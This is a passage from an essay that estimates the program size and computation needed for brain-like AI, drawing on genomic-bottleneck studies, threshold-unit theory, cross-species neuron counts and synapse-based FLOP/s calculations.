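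Myers and Novella are right that an adult brain contains much more information than the genome. But a child with ordinary care learns to see and talk, whereas a chip never acquires software from its surroundings. If the program is a learner, its input from the environment is training data, like the text that *nanochat* downloads. This data adds to the parameters and the training computation, but it adds to the code only if somebody also has to build the environment, for example by simulating a body with two eyes and a world for them to look at.

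Kurzweil also argued that much of the brain is repetition. By his count, the cerebellum repeats a module with four types of neurons about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Novella objected that each copy has its own meaningful pattern of connections to other regions and to the body. Myers made a similar point about pyramidal neurons, and added that the genome doesn't specify the differences between them. This addition helps Kurzweil, because differences that aren't in the genome come from chance or from interactions during growth and experience, and the programmer doesn't have to list the connections one by one to allow for these.

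Myers is most convincing when he argues that the program would be hard to find. There are 2^200,000,000 different files of 25 million bytes, and knowing the length doesn't help much in choosing among them. Myers complained that Kurzweil offered no method beyond the exponential growth of technology, and correctly predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer an unknown protein's sequence and get back a complete description of its functions. AlphaFold has since made it routine to predict a protein's shape, which Myers had listed as an unsolved first step, but the shape doesn't fully describe what a protein does.

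### The genomic bottleneck

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, starts from the same mismatch between genome and brain but focuses more on what animals can do at birth. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he calculates how much information it would take to list the brain's connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, even without their strengths. That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, a ratio Zador rounds up to a million.

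A small enough animal doesn't have this problem. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024), a later paper from Zador's group, gives the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A table of which neurons connect to which needs 302², or about 91,000, bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, so the worm could inherit its wiring as a table. People can inherit only rules for wiring. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors," for example, produces a grid of any size.

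Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and emphasizes how much behavior the genome still encodes. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the same kind of burrow as their biological parents. Animals don't start life as the blank notebook that Turing imagined, and Zador concludes that most of their behavior comes from the genome and much less from clever learning algorithms.

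On this view, evolution finds the rules for wiring an animal's brain over hundreds of millions of years, and learning adjusts the resulting brain within one lifetime. Training an artificial network from random weights has to replace both processes, and Hutter had acknowledged that a short program might not be able to replace evolution in a reasonable time.

Zador also notes that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. He infers that the human genome could have been much larger, and that its small size may be an advantage because it favors general rules over detailed ones. The lungfish is also a reason not to treat the length of a genome as a measure of anything in the brain. Length is only an upper limit, so Ajeya Cotra's later use of genome size to estimate how many parameters an AI system would need also calls for caution.

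### Compressing a network into a small genome

Shuvaev's team tested whether a short set of wiring rules can encode a skill. They used a large artificial network to perform a task and a small one to act as its genome by generating its weights. In the simplest test, each neuron in the large network has a label of ten binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair generates all of the large network's weights.

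The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They put the small network's approximations into the large network and repeated the cycle, 500 times in the simplest test. This pushed the large network toward weights that worked well and had a short description. The researchers then measured how well the large network performed with the weights the small one generated, before any more training.

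The large network for recognizing handwritten digits had 636,010 parameters. A small network with 1,973 parameters could generate a version of it that was right 94 percent of the time. A smaller one, with 613 parameters, could generate a version that was right 79 percent of the time.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy with generated weights | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
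| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Color photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Random guessing would score 10 percent on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy fell to that level, so the small network had learned which weight each connection should have. The method did even better on the video game *BeamRider*, where play remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. On a harder task, making a simulated cheetah run, the team highlighted a compression of only 4.9-fold, which gave nearly full performance on the first attempt.

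Compression sometimes improved behavior. Cheetahs trained in the ordinary way often moved by tumbling or sliding on their backs, while those with generated weights ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50 percent. But on the photographs, the generated weights gave the network only a head start, after which it learned no faster than any other network at the same level. Weights generated for digits slowed the learning of a similar task with pictures of clothing.

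These results support the idea that a short description can produce a large network that works immediately, but the ratios are far below the brain's 600,000. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks might allow much higher ratios, though they tested nothing close to the size of a brain. They also found the weights by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each one, a shortcut that isn't available to evolution.

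A larger limitation is that each of these small genomes encodes one narrow skill, while a genome for general intelligence has to produce a good learner. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) comes closer, because its small genome encodes rules for changing connections instead of the connections themselves. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applied the genomic bottleneck to networks with feedback loops. On two tasks, the generated networks performed as well as directly trained ones, and their weights were much easier to compress.

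### Inborn drives as part of the program

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second part of a series on brain-like AGI, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, suggests that more than 90 percent of the brain by volume exists only to run algorithms that start with no useful knowledge. Their output is useless early in life and improves with experience. Byrnes includes the cortex, the cerebellum and several other structures in this learning subsystem. According to the next part, *Two subsystems*, it has billions or trillions of adjustable parameters, but the genome has to specify only its learning algorithms, its architecture and some settings.

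Byrnes calls the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the steering subsystem. It contains inborn drives and reflexes, and it sends signals somewhat like the rewards in AI training to the learning subsystem. A squirrel and a person could have similar learning algorithms and still learn very different things because their signals differ.

A loss function is a formula that scores a network's output during training. A language model can learn a great deal from one simple loss function, which scores its predictions of the next token. The scientist Adam Marblestone told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone*, that evolution may have built many loss functions into the brain, for different areas and stages of development. He compared them to "a lot of Python code." In his essay for Asterisk magazine, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he dates this idea to 2016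 and credits Byrnes with the division into two subsystems.

If they are right, the learning algorithm could be a small part of Kurzweil's 25 million bytes, and drives and training signals could take up much of the rest. That would partly reconcile Minsky's many mechanisms with Nielsen's hope for a few principles, since most of the special-purpose machinery would lie outside the cortex. A machine that only does cognitive work could leave out hunger and thirst, but it might still need curiosity and an interest in other people, if those are what lead children to learn language and much else. Developers would have to write such signals into the program or find training data that makes them unnecessary.

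The distribution of cell types gives the proposal some support. Deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types, even though most neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum. Building many specialized types presumably takes more genetic instructions than building many copies of a few types. But this evidence is indirect, because nobody has measured how much of the genome specifies each subsystem.

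Some of Zador's examples fit the proposal less easily. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, and people and other primates have a specific area of cortex for perceiving faces. Zador suggests that animals build on inborn circuitry when they learn particular faces. Byrnes's account would have to place the initial preference in the steering subsystem and have the cortex learn the rest. If the cortex instead starts with much specialized wiring for faces, language and other purposes, the learning part of the program is larger than Byrnes and Marblestone suppose.

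## The argument that neurons are simple and numerous

The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so it has to build most of the brain by repeating parts according to rules. Many people suppose that the repeated part, the neuron, does something very simple, and that intelligence comes from having billions of neurons with suitable connections. The argument has two premises:

1. Simple threshold units can compute any function, provided there are enough of them and they have the right connections.
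2. Brains with very different abilities contain much the same neurons. They differ mainly in how many neurons they have and how these connect.

If neurons are simple and numerous, differences in ability can come from how many there are and how they are connected, and a brain model may be able to omit most of what happens inside each neuron. Both premises are well supported, but the inference from them to this conclusion is weaker.

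### Logic from threshold units

The mathematical case goes back to *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943). Their model neuron either fires or stays silent at each tick of a clock. It fires if enough of its excitatory synapses were active one tick earlier and none of its inhibitory synapses were. They assumed that the number needed doesn't depend on where the synapses sit, so the model is a point neuron, in which the shape of the dendrites has no effect.

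Such units can do basic logic. A neuron with two inputs computes OR if it needs one active input to fire, and AND if it needs both. An inhibitory synapse provides NOT.

McCulloch and Pitts used these pieces to reproduce an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment can feel hot, while longer contact feels cold. Their circuit has a heat receptor, a cold receptor and four other neurons:

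- A fires one step after the cold receptor.
- B fires if, one step earlier, A fired and the cold receptor didn't.
- "Feels cold" fires if A and the cold receptor both fired one step earlier.
- "Feels hot" fires if B or the heat receptor fired one step earlier.

Suppose the cold receptor fires only at step 0. Then A fires at step 1, B at step 2 and "feels hot" at step 3, while "feels cold" never fires. If the receptor keeps firing, "feels cold" starts at step 2 and B stays silent. (B does fire once the cold finally stops, so the circuit also gives a flash of heat at the end of a long touch, which isn't part of the illusion as McCulloch and Pitts describe it.)

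They proved that a circuit of this kind exists for any logical rule about the recent past of its inputs, unless the rule requires a neuron to fire when every input has been silent. A network with loops can also respond to events indefinitely far in the past. If it is given a tape to read and write, it can compute any number that a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer, can compute.

McCulloch and Pitts also showed that fixed, simple units can replace more complicated ones. For example, if a neuron's threshold rises after it fires, a group of neurons with fixed thresholds and some extra loops can do the same job. Fixed units can also replace synapses that change with learning. This helps the argument less than it seems to, because it trades complexity within each unit for a larger number of units. McCulloch and Pitts also didn't think real neurons worked this way. They warned that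 the formal equivalence was not a factual explanation, and they attributed changes of threshold to continuous electrical and chemical processes.

Their proof also sets no useful limit on how many neurons a task takes. One example is a circuit that tells whether an odd number of its 32 inputs are active. The most direct design has one neuron for every input pattern that should produce a yes, plus a final neuron that fires if any of those fires, for a total of about 2.1 billion neurons. A better design compares the inputs in pairs, then compares the results in pairs, and so on. It needs only 93 neurons, three for each of 31 comparisons. But most functions of many inputs have no small circuit, because there are vastly more functions than small circuits.

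### Approximating any continuous function

Many quantities that a brain deals with, such as brightness or the angle of a joint, vary continuously. The universal approximation theorem covers these. George Cybenko proved a well-known version in 1989, for networks that compute

F(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

Each of the N terms is one unit. It multiplies the inputs x by its weights w, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the total through σ, a smoothed version of a threshold. The network multiplies each unit's output by a further weight v and adds up the results. According to the theorem, with enough units and suitable weights, F can match any continuous function over a limited range of inputs to within any margin of error above zero, everywhere in that range.

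*Neural Networks and Deep Learning* has a chapter that proves visually that enough simple units can approximate any curve. A unit with a very large weight acts like a sudden step, and enough steps of the right heights make a staircase that follows the curve. To follow x² between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, a staircase needs about 50 levels.

With more inputs, the method becomes impractical. Dividing each of ten inputs into 50 parts produces 50¹⁰ (about 10¹⁷) regions, at least a hundred times the number of synapses in a human brain. Networks with several layers can do much better on functions that have some structure, but the theorem doesn't specify which functions those are.

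Finding a network's weights is a separate problem. In the late 1980s Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a network of just three threshold units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Training usually works well in practice, but people learned that from experiments.

Ordinary polynomials are also universal in this sense. Mathematicians have known since 1885 that they can approximate any continuous function over a limited range. The theorem for neural networks removes the objection that some tasks might be beyond simple units however many there are, but it gives almost no reason to think that a brain-sized number of them is enough.

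### Neuron counts across species

The best evidence for the second premise comes from cell counts. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed a method in which researchers turn brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, count the nuclei in small samples, and use an antibody to identify which ones came from neurons. The method made it practical to compare whole brains.

Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reported that brain mass increases faster with the number of neurons in rodents than in primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy because the neurons are also larger, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as heavy because the average neuron stays about the same size. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain therefore has 3.7 billion neurons, while there are 1.6 billion in the 75-gram brain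 of the capybara, a giant rodent whose behavior is far less flexible.

Humans roughly fit the primate pattern, which predicts 93 billion neurons for a brain of 1.5 kilograms. The average count was 86 billion. The fit is worse for the cortex, which has 16 billion neurons where the pattern predicts 25 billion. That is more than a third below the prediction, though Herculano-Houzel calls it slightly below expectations. Goriely, who disputed the figure of 86 billion, also objected to building scaling laws on so few brains. The objection is fair for the exact exponents, but the gap between rodents and primates is probably too large for small samples to explain, since a rodent brain as heavy as a human's would have only about 12 billion neurons.

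Bird brains lack the six-layered cortex of mammals. According to *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, the pallium (the part of the brain that includes the cortex in mammals) has as many neurons in some crows and parrots as in some primates. These birds also use tools and show other abilities comparable to those of primates. Having many neurons may therefore matter more than arranging them as mammals do.

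*Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* reports that almost all the brain structures and cell types found in mice also occur in primates, though it also reports substantial differences between species. Herculano-Houzel estimates that people have about three times as many neurons as gorillas. One extra round of division in the cells that produce neurons can double the number of neurons, so tripling it takes fewer than two extra rounds. Evolution could add those rounds much more easily than it could redesign the neuron, and it had only several million years.

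This is a good argument that the number of neurons matters, but it leaves open how simple a neuron is. Evolution might have produced a very complicated neuron hundreds of millions of years ago and reused it ever since. Mice, monkeys and people would then have much the same complicated neurons, and their neuron counts would be the same as the ones we observe.

### Elephants and whales

Elephants are an apparent exception to the idea that ability depends on the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human figure. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, among other things. The elephant's cortex weighed more than twice as much as a person's but had only 5.6 billion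 neurons, about a third as many.

The usual reply is that thinking depends on the cortex. Most neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which are tiny and typically receive only about four or five inputs each. The elephant may need so many granule cells for its trunk, which has about 90,000 muscle bundles according to *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants*, or for communicating with very low sounds.

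The reply is plausible, but it changes the hypothesis. Herculano-Houzel had previously tied ability to the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, a measure by which elephants should be much more capable than people, and had suggested in 2009 that elephants might have far fewer neurons than people. That suggestion was right for the cortex but badly wrong for the whole brain. If a cerebellar neuron contributes much less to thinking than a cortical one, then a neuron's type and connections matter as well as the number of neurons.

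Whales seemed to be evidence against even the revised hypothesis. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) reported that the long-finned pilot whale has over 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than any other mammal studied, including humans.

That count now looks doubtful. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, found 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex of a minke whale, where an earlier study of the species had reported 12.8 billion. The earlier team had examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Avelino-de-Souza's team argues that the pilot whale study also sampled too little tissue, and the group had earlier predicted that a pilot whale's cortex would have around 3 billion neurons. The new count comes from a single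 animal, and Herculano-Houzel is one of its authors, so it isn't a neutral test. Still, 215 neurons is a very small sample for an estimate in the billions, and nobody has yet recounted a pilot whale with the newer method.

In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025), Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues withdrew an argument they had made against Herculano-Houzel using the old whale figures. They still consider neuron counts a noisy guide to ability. Across mammals, body mass accounts for 78 to 82 percent of the variation in the number of neurons in the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex, and for around 90 percent among primates. Some of a large animal's extra neurons may therefore just serve its larger body. Within a species, the evidence is mixed. Researchers who bred guppies for larger brains found some benefit from having more neurons, but a study of laboratory mice found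 none.

### One cortex with many uses

The second premise would be stronger if the cortex used one circuit everywhere. Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that it does, and that regions for sight, hearing and movement differ mainly in where they get their inputs and send their outputs. On this view, a larger cortex has more copies of the same circuit.

One piece of supporting evidence has not held up. In 1980 Rockel and colleagues reported that the number of neurons beneath a square millimeter of cortex was nearly constant across species. But the elephant study reported an average of about 10,800 for the elephant it examined, compared with 80,000 for people and 123,000 for squirrel monkeys. Evolution therefore can't have enlarged the cortex just by adding identical columns. This doesn't refute Mountcastle, since sparse and dense tissue could still follow the same procedure.

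The rewired ferrets that Nielsen cites are better evidence for a shared procedure. Mriganka Sur's team damaged the normal targets of the nerve fibers from the eyes and cut off the input from the ears to the auditory thalamus, a relay station for sound. The fibers from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes the map of orientations that developed there.

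A companion paper by von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, examined whether the animals experienced these signals as light or as sound. The team had rewired only one hemisphere. Using the normal hemisphere, the ferrets learned to go to one spout for a reward after a light and to another after a sound. When the researchers then presented lights in the part of the visual field served only by the rewired pathway, the ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to light. They could also tell striped patterns apart through this pathway, though less sharply than through a normal one.

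So the input strongly influenced what the region became, but didn't fully determine it. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, found that rewiring changed the connections between the two hemispheres but left the pattern of connections from thalamus to cortex unchanged. Some of the auditory layout was evidently in place regardless of what the animal saw. The operation also changed the input to the neurons, not the neurons themselves, so the result would be the same if each neuron is a complicated device that can adapt to either sense.

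### Interchangeable nonlinearities

Engineers have shown that very simple units can do a great deal. A typical artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed function, called the nonlinearity or activation function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

A network needs some nonlinearity, because stacking purely linear layers gains nothing. If one layer doubles its input and the next triples it, a single layer that multiplies by six can replace both. But the exact shape of the nonlinearity matters little. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues proved that the universal approximation theorem holds for essentially any nonlinearity that isn't a polynomial. GPT-2 uses a smooth curve called GELU, while Karpathy's *nanochat* uses the square of ReLU. In *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), Prajit Ramachandran,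 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used a computer to search through many candidates. Replacing ReLU with the best one improved the accuracy of two image classifiers by 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points.

By analogy, the exact curve that relates a neuron's input to its firing may not matter much to what a brain can do. That seems reasonable for a machine that learns from scratch, because training adjusts the weights to suit whatever curve the designer chose. It is much less reasonable for a copy of a particular brain. Changing the curve in a trained network usually ruins its performance, because the weights fit the original curve.

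The analogy also covers only units that apply a function to a single total and return a single number. It doesn't extend to a neuron whose branches each process their own inputs before combining the results, because that neuron would be more like a small network than a unit with a different curve. Language models also do more than add and threshold. Their attention layers, which let the model use earlier parts of a text, multiply signals together, which a point neuron can't do in one step.

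### Thousands of cell types

Neurons aren't all alike. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues published *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain*, an atlas based on more than three million cell nuclei from about a hundred places in the brain. They sorted the cells by which genes were active, which gave 461 clusters with 3,313 subclusters, most of them neurons. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* lists the diversity of neuron types among the contributors to an animal's range of behavior, but says it focuses on the number of neurons partly because that is easier to measure.

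How much this adds to a program depends on how the types differ. If every type is the same basic model with different settings, such as its threshold and how fast its voltage decays, it adds little. A hundred settings of two bytes each for 3,313 types take up about 660,000 bytes, under 3 percent of the 25 million bytes that Kurzweil allowed for the brain. If each type instead needs its own page of code, at 2,000 characters a page, the total is 6.6 million bytes. The wiring rules could take up more space than the neurons, since a table with one byte for every pairing of types would be 11 million bytes. A program like that starts to resemble Minsky's many mechanisms, though it would still be far shorter than a web browser.

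The number of neuron types has a smaller effect on the computation needed to run a model. Each simulated neuron uses only the rules for its own type, so having 3,000 types instead of three needn't add any arithmetic. Many types may also function similarly. Gene activity reflects which molecules a cell makes, including those for growth and upkeep, so two cells with different gene activity could still respond to their inputs in nearly the same way. Nobody knows how many of the 3,313 types a working model would have to distinguish.

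### How many simple units replace one neuron

The most basic objection is that the success of artificial units doesn't show that biological neurons are equally simple. This is correct, but it doesn't matter for some purposes, such as building an AGI. Simple units can be good enough for that even if evolution used something more elaborate.

The number of simple units needed to reproduce what one neuron does matters a great deal for estimates of computation that start from the brain. McCulloch and Pitts showed how one neuron could require more than one unit when they replaced a neuron whose threshold changes with chains and loops of simple neurons. If each neuron required a thousand units, the code would hardly grow, but 86 billion neurons would correspond to 8.6 × 10¹³ units, and an estimate that counted one unit per neuron would be too low by a factor of a thousand. The theorems, cell counts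 and ferret experiments can't show whether a neuron is equivalent to one unit or a thousand, because none of them measures what a single neuron does with its inputs.

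## Counting the brain's signals to estimate its computation

Researchers can estimate the brain's computation without knowing everything a neuron does, by counting the signals that neurons exchange. The reasoning is that a process inside a cell can affect behavior only if it changes the signals which that cell sends to others. A program that sent the right signals at the right times could leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. Neuroscientists mostly study one kind of signal, the spike arriving at a synapse, and the standard calculation counts those:

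FLOP/s for synapses = number of synapses × spikes per second at each × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Multiplying the low values gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high values gives 10¹⁷. The synapse count and the firing rate each contribute a factor of ten to that gap, and the FLOP per spike contributes a factor of a hundred. Multiplying the logarithmic midpoints of the ranges gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

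### How often neurons fire

Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and several older estimates of the brain's computation assumed an average about that high. Recordings from living brains usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. Even these rates probably overstate the average, because an experimenter is unlikely to notice a neuron that hardly ever fires. *Neuron firing rates in humans*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reports that around 90 percent of neurons seem to be "silent" in this sense. It suggests dividing many published rates by about ten.

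Energy use provides a check that doesn't depend on which neurons an electrode happens to pick up. During a spike, charged atoms cross the cell's membrane, and the cell has to spend energy pumping them back. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, took an existing energy analysis of rat neurons, scaled it up for the larger neurons of the human cortex, and worked out how many spikes the cortex can afford. The main steps are easy to follow with the figures that Carlsmith and AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) quote:

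- Brain scans show that each gram of cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per minute. One glucose molecule yields around 30 molecules of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, so the whole cortex uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute, or 5.7 × 10¹⁹ per second.
- Spiking takes about 13 percent of that, or 7.4 × 10¹⁸ per second.
- One spike costs about 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules, so the cortex can afford 3.1 × 10⁹ spikes per second.
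- Divided among 16 billion neurons, that is 0.19 spikes per second each.

The published figure is 0.16 spikes per second, which implies a slightly higher neuron count. Any of these inputs could be wrong, but it is hard to raise the result very far. When Lennie chose values that all tended to understate the energy a spike uses, the average rose only to 0.94. At 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body. AI Impacts combined several kinds of evidence and estimated 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy argument and uses 0.1 to 1.

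The argument covers only the cortex, which has less than a fifth of the brain's neurons. Leaving out the rest matters less than that fraction suggests, because the calculation counts synapses rather than neurons. The tiny granule cells that make up most of the cerebellum have about 3.5 × 10¹¹ inputs in total, less than one percent of even the low figure for the whole brain. The cerebellum also contains larger cells with very many inputs, but far fewer of them.

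The brain's energy supply may also rule out some combinations of synapse count and firing rate. Synapses use energy when spikes arrive, so a brain with 10¹⁵ synapses might not have enough energy for each to receive one spike per second. Carlsmith mentions this possibility without pursuing it. If it is right, the top of the range is too high, regardless of what each spike does.

### What a synapse does with a spike

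A point neuron needs only one FLOP per arriving spike, to add the synapse's weight to the neuron's voltage. Artificial networks also multiply each weight by its input, but a spike either arrives or it doesn't, so the input would always be one or zero and the program can skip the multiplication.

When a spike reaches a real synapse, the terminal releases neurotransmitter only some of the time, with a probability below 10 percent at some synapses and above 90 percent at others. Most network models leave this out, but a program can imitate it with little computation by drawing a random number. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that it is an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in more complicated ways.

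The effect of a spike also builds up and fades over several milliseconds, as channels in the receiving neuron open and close. The simple model replaces this with one instantaneous jump. The timing could matter, because two inputs have a larger combined effect when they overlap. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs brain-inspired electronics, budgeted 40 FLOP per spike for this process in 2010. Sarpeshkar added one more for the weight and at least ten for learning, for a total of roughly 50. Two of the experts Carlsmith interviewed thought a model could summarize the process easily or omit it.

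The upper figure of 100 FLOP is an allowance rather than a measurement, large enough to cover Sarpeshkar's estimate and leave some room for whatever else happens at a synapse. Carlsmith says he started with one FLOP as the default and then considered what another one or two factors of ten would cover.

### Counting time steps instead of spikes

The calculation so far charges nothing for a synapse that is waiting for a spike. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at regular intervals, often every millisecond. With one FLOP per update, the sum becomes:

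10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 1,000 updates per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

If each spike through a synapse takes one FLOP, the brain's computation comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Using one FLOP per synapse every millisecond instead gives 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, at least a thousand times as much. Updating ten times as often would raise the estimate to between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹, while 100 FLOP per synapse every millisecond would give 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰. The choice between counting spikes and counting time steps therefore affects the total more than any of the three factors in the original calculation.

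For a simple synapse, the extra updates are wasted, since at one spike per second or less, at most one update in a thousand would have a spike to process. A team that included IBM's Dharmendra Modha avoided this in a 2009 simulation of cortex by updating the neurons at every step but the synapses only when spikes arrived. Even if a quantity at the synapse decays steadily between spikes, the program can calculate all the decay at once when the next spike arrives.

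That shortcut fails if many quantities at a synapse keep affecting one another between spikes in ways that no short formula can summarize. Such a model might need the regular updates. It is also hard to take full advantage of inactivity on current chips, which often spend time multiplying by zero. Carlsmith treats this as an engineering problem, which seems fair for an estimate of the arithmetic required, but anyone building the machine would have to solve it.

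### Deciding when to fire

A program also has to work out when each neuron fires. This can take about as much computation as processing the signals at synapses, even though there are 1,000 to 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons, because models usually check every neuron at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, a neuron that fires once per second is checked about a thousand times between spikes.

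The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the model. For a simple threshold unit, applying a function such as ReLU takes about one FLOP once the additions are done. Izhikevich's model tracks the neuron's voltage over time with two equations whose only nonlinear term is the square of the voltage. The Hodgkin-Huxley model has separate equations for the channels that let different charged atoms through the membrane. Its single-compartment version uses one voltage for the entire cell, so it ignores the shape of the dendrites.

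| Model | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1,000 | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, single compartment | 120 | 10,000 | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |

The range happens to match the one for synapses. Carlsmith took the FLOP figures for the last two models from a 2004 comparison by Izhikevich without checking them, and Izhikevich had an interest in showing that his own model needed little computation. The comparison does give a reason to prefer his model to the simplest spiking models, which need only about 5 FLOP per millisecond but can't reproduce some common behavior of real neurons, such as firing more slowly as a steady input continues.

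Shorter time steps would raise these figures. A 1998 study by David Hansel and colleagues found that networks of simple neurons simulated with standard methods synchronized incorrectly unless the steps were very short. Steps of a thousandth of a millisecond would raise the Izhikevich figure to about 10¹⁸. But the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith typically uses one-millisecond steps, and his simulations of simple spiking neurons can recognize handwritten numbers and predict sequences of them.

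The required computation could also be lower. Paul Christiano suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over many steps and then calculate all its spikes for that period together. Sarpeshkar counted computation only when a neuron fired, using one millisecond of the Hodgkin-Huxley model, or 1,200 FLOP, for each spike. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, that reduces the total for 10¹¹ neurons from about 10¹⁷ to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

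Carlsmith guesses that the Hodgkin-Huxley model has more detail than a machine would need to match human performance, and he has the impression that many computational neuroscientists agree. Christiano, arguing from computer science, found it hard to name any function for which the Hodgkin-Huxley equations offer something useful that simpler components lack. This is a good reason to doubt that an engineer would choose those equations, but evolution may have found uses for them that an engineer wouldn't think of. None of the three models includes dendrites. One network that imitates a neuron with its dendrites would need about 10²¹ FLOP/s when scaled to a whole brain.

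### The cost of learning

The computation counted so far could run with fixed weights. People learn while they work, so a machine that matched them at every task would have to change its weights as it ran. Nobody knows what rule the brain uses for this, but some candidate rules require a known amount of computation.

Hebbian rules, the oldest family of candidates, strengthen or weaken a synapse according to when the neurons on either side of it fire. Some also use a reward signal. Each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP, so updating at every arriving spike would require between 3 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

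Artificial networks generally learn by gradient descent. Carlsmith estimates that running a network while it learns this way takes about twice as much computation as running it without learning, reasoning that working backward through the network takes about as much computation as running it forward. The rule of thumb for language models is three times as much. The difference is trivial in a range that spans four powers of ten, and several experts favored a multiplier of about this size. Neuroscientists have long argued about whether the brain does anything like gradient descent.

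Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a more complex model of the synapse in 2016. If a synapse changes easily, new experiences soon overwrite old memories, but if it resists change, it can't learn much. Their model synapse has several linked variables, some of which change quickly and others slowly, so that it can store new memories without losing old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimated that a network of these synapses would need 2 to 30 times as much computation as one with a single number per synapse. When Christos Kaplanis and colleagues added 30 such variables per synapse to learning programs in 2018, the programs took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

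Some forms of learning happen too rarely to add much to the estimate. In adult mice, 3 to 5 percent of the spines on dendrites disappeared over two weeks, and a similar share formed. If 4 percent of the 10¹⁴ synapses in a human brain were replaced every two weeks, there would be about 3 million replacements per second, compared with at least 10¹³ spikes arriving at synapses per second. A program could use a million FLOP for every replacement and still need only about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s. This doesn't include the steps that lead up to each replacement, which could take far more computation than the replacement itself if the program has to keep checking whether each synapse should change.

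Lennie estimates that the cortex uses more than half of its energy to keep neurons ready to fire and to fire them, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If computation were proportional to energy use, including learning would at most double the estimate. But the two are only loosely related, because simulating a process that uses little energy can take a great deal of arithmetic.

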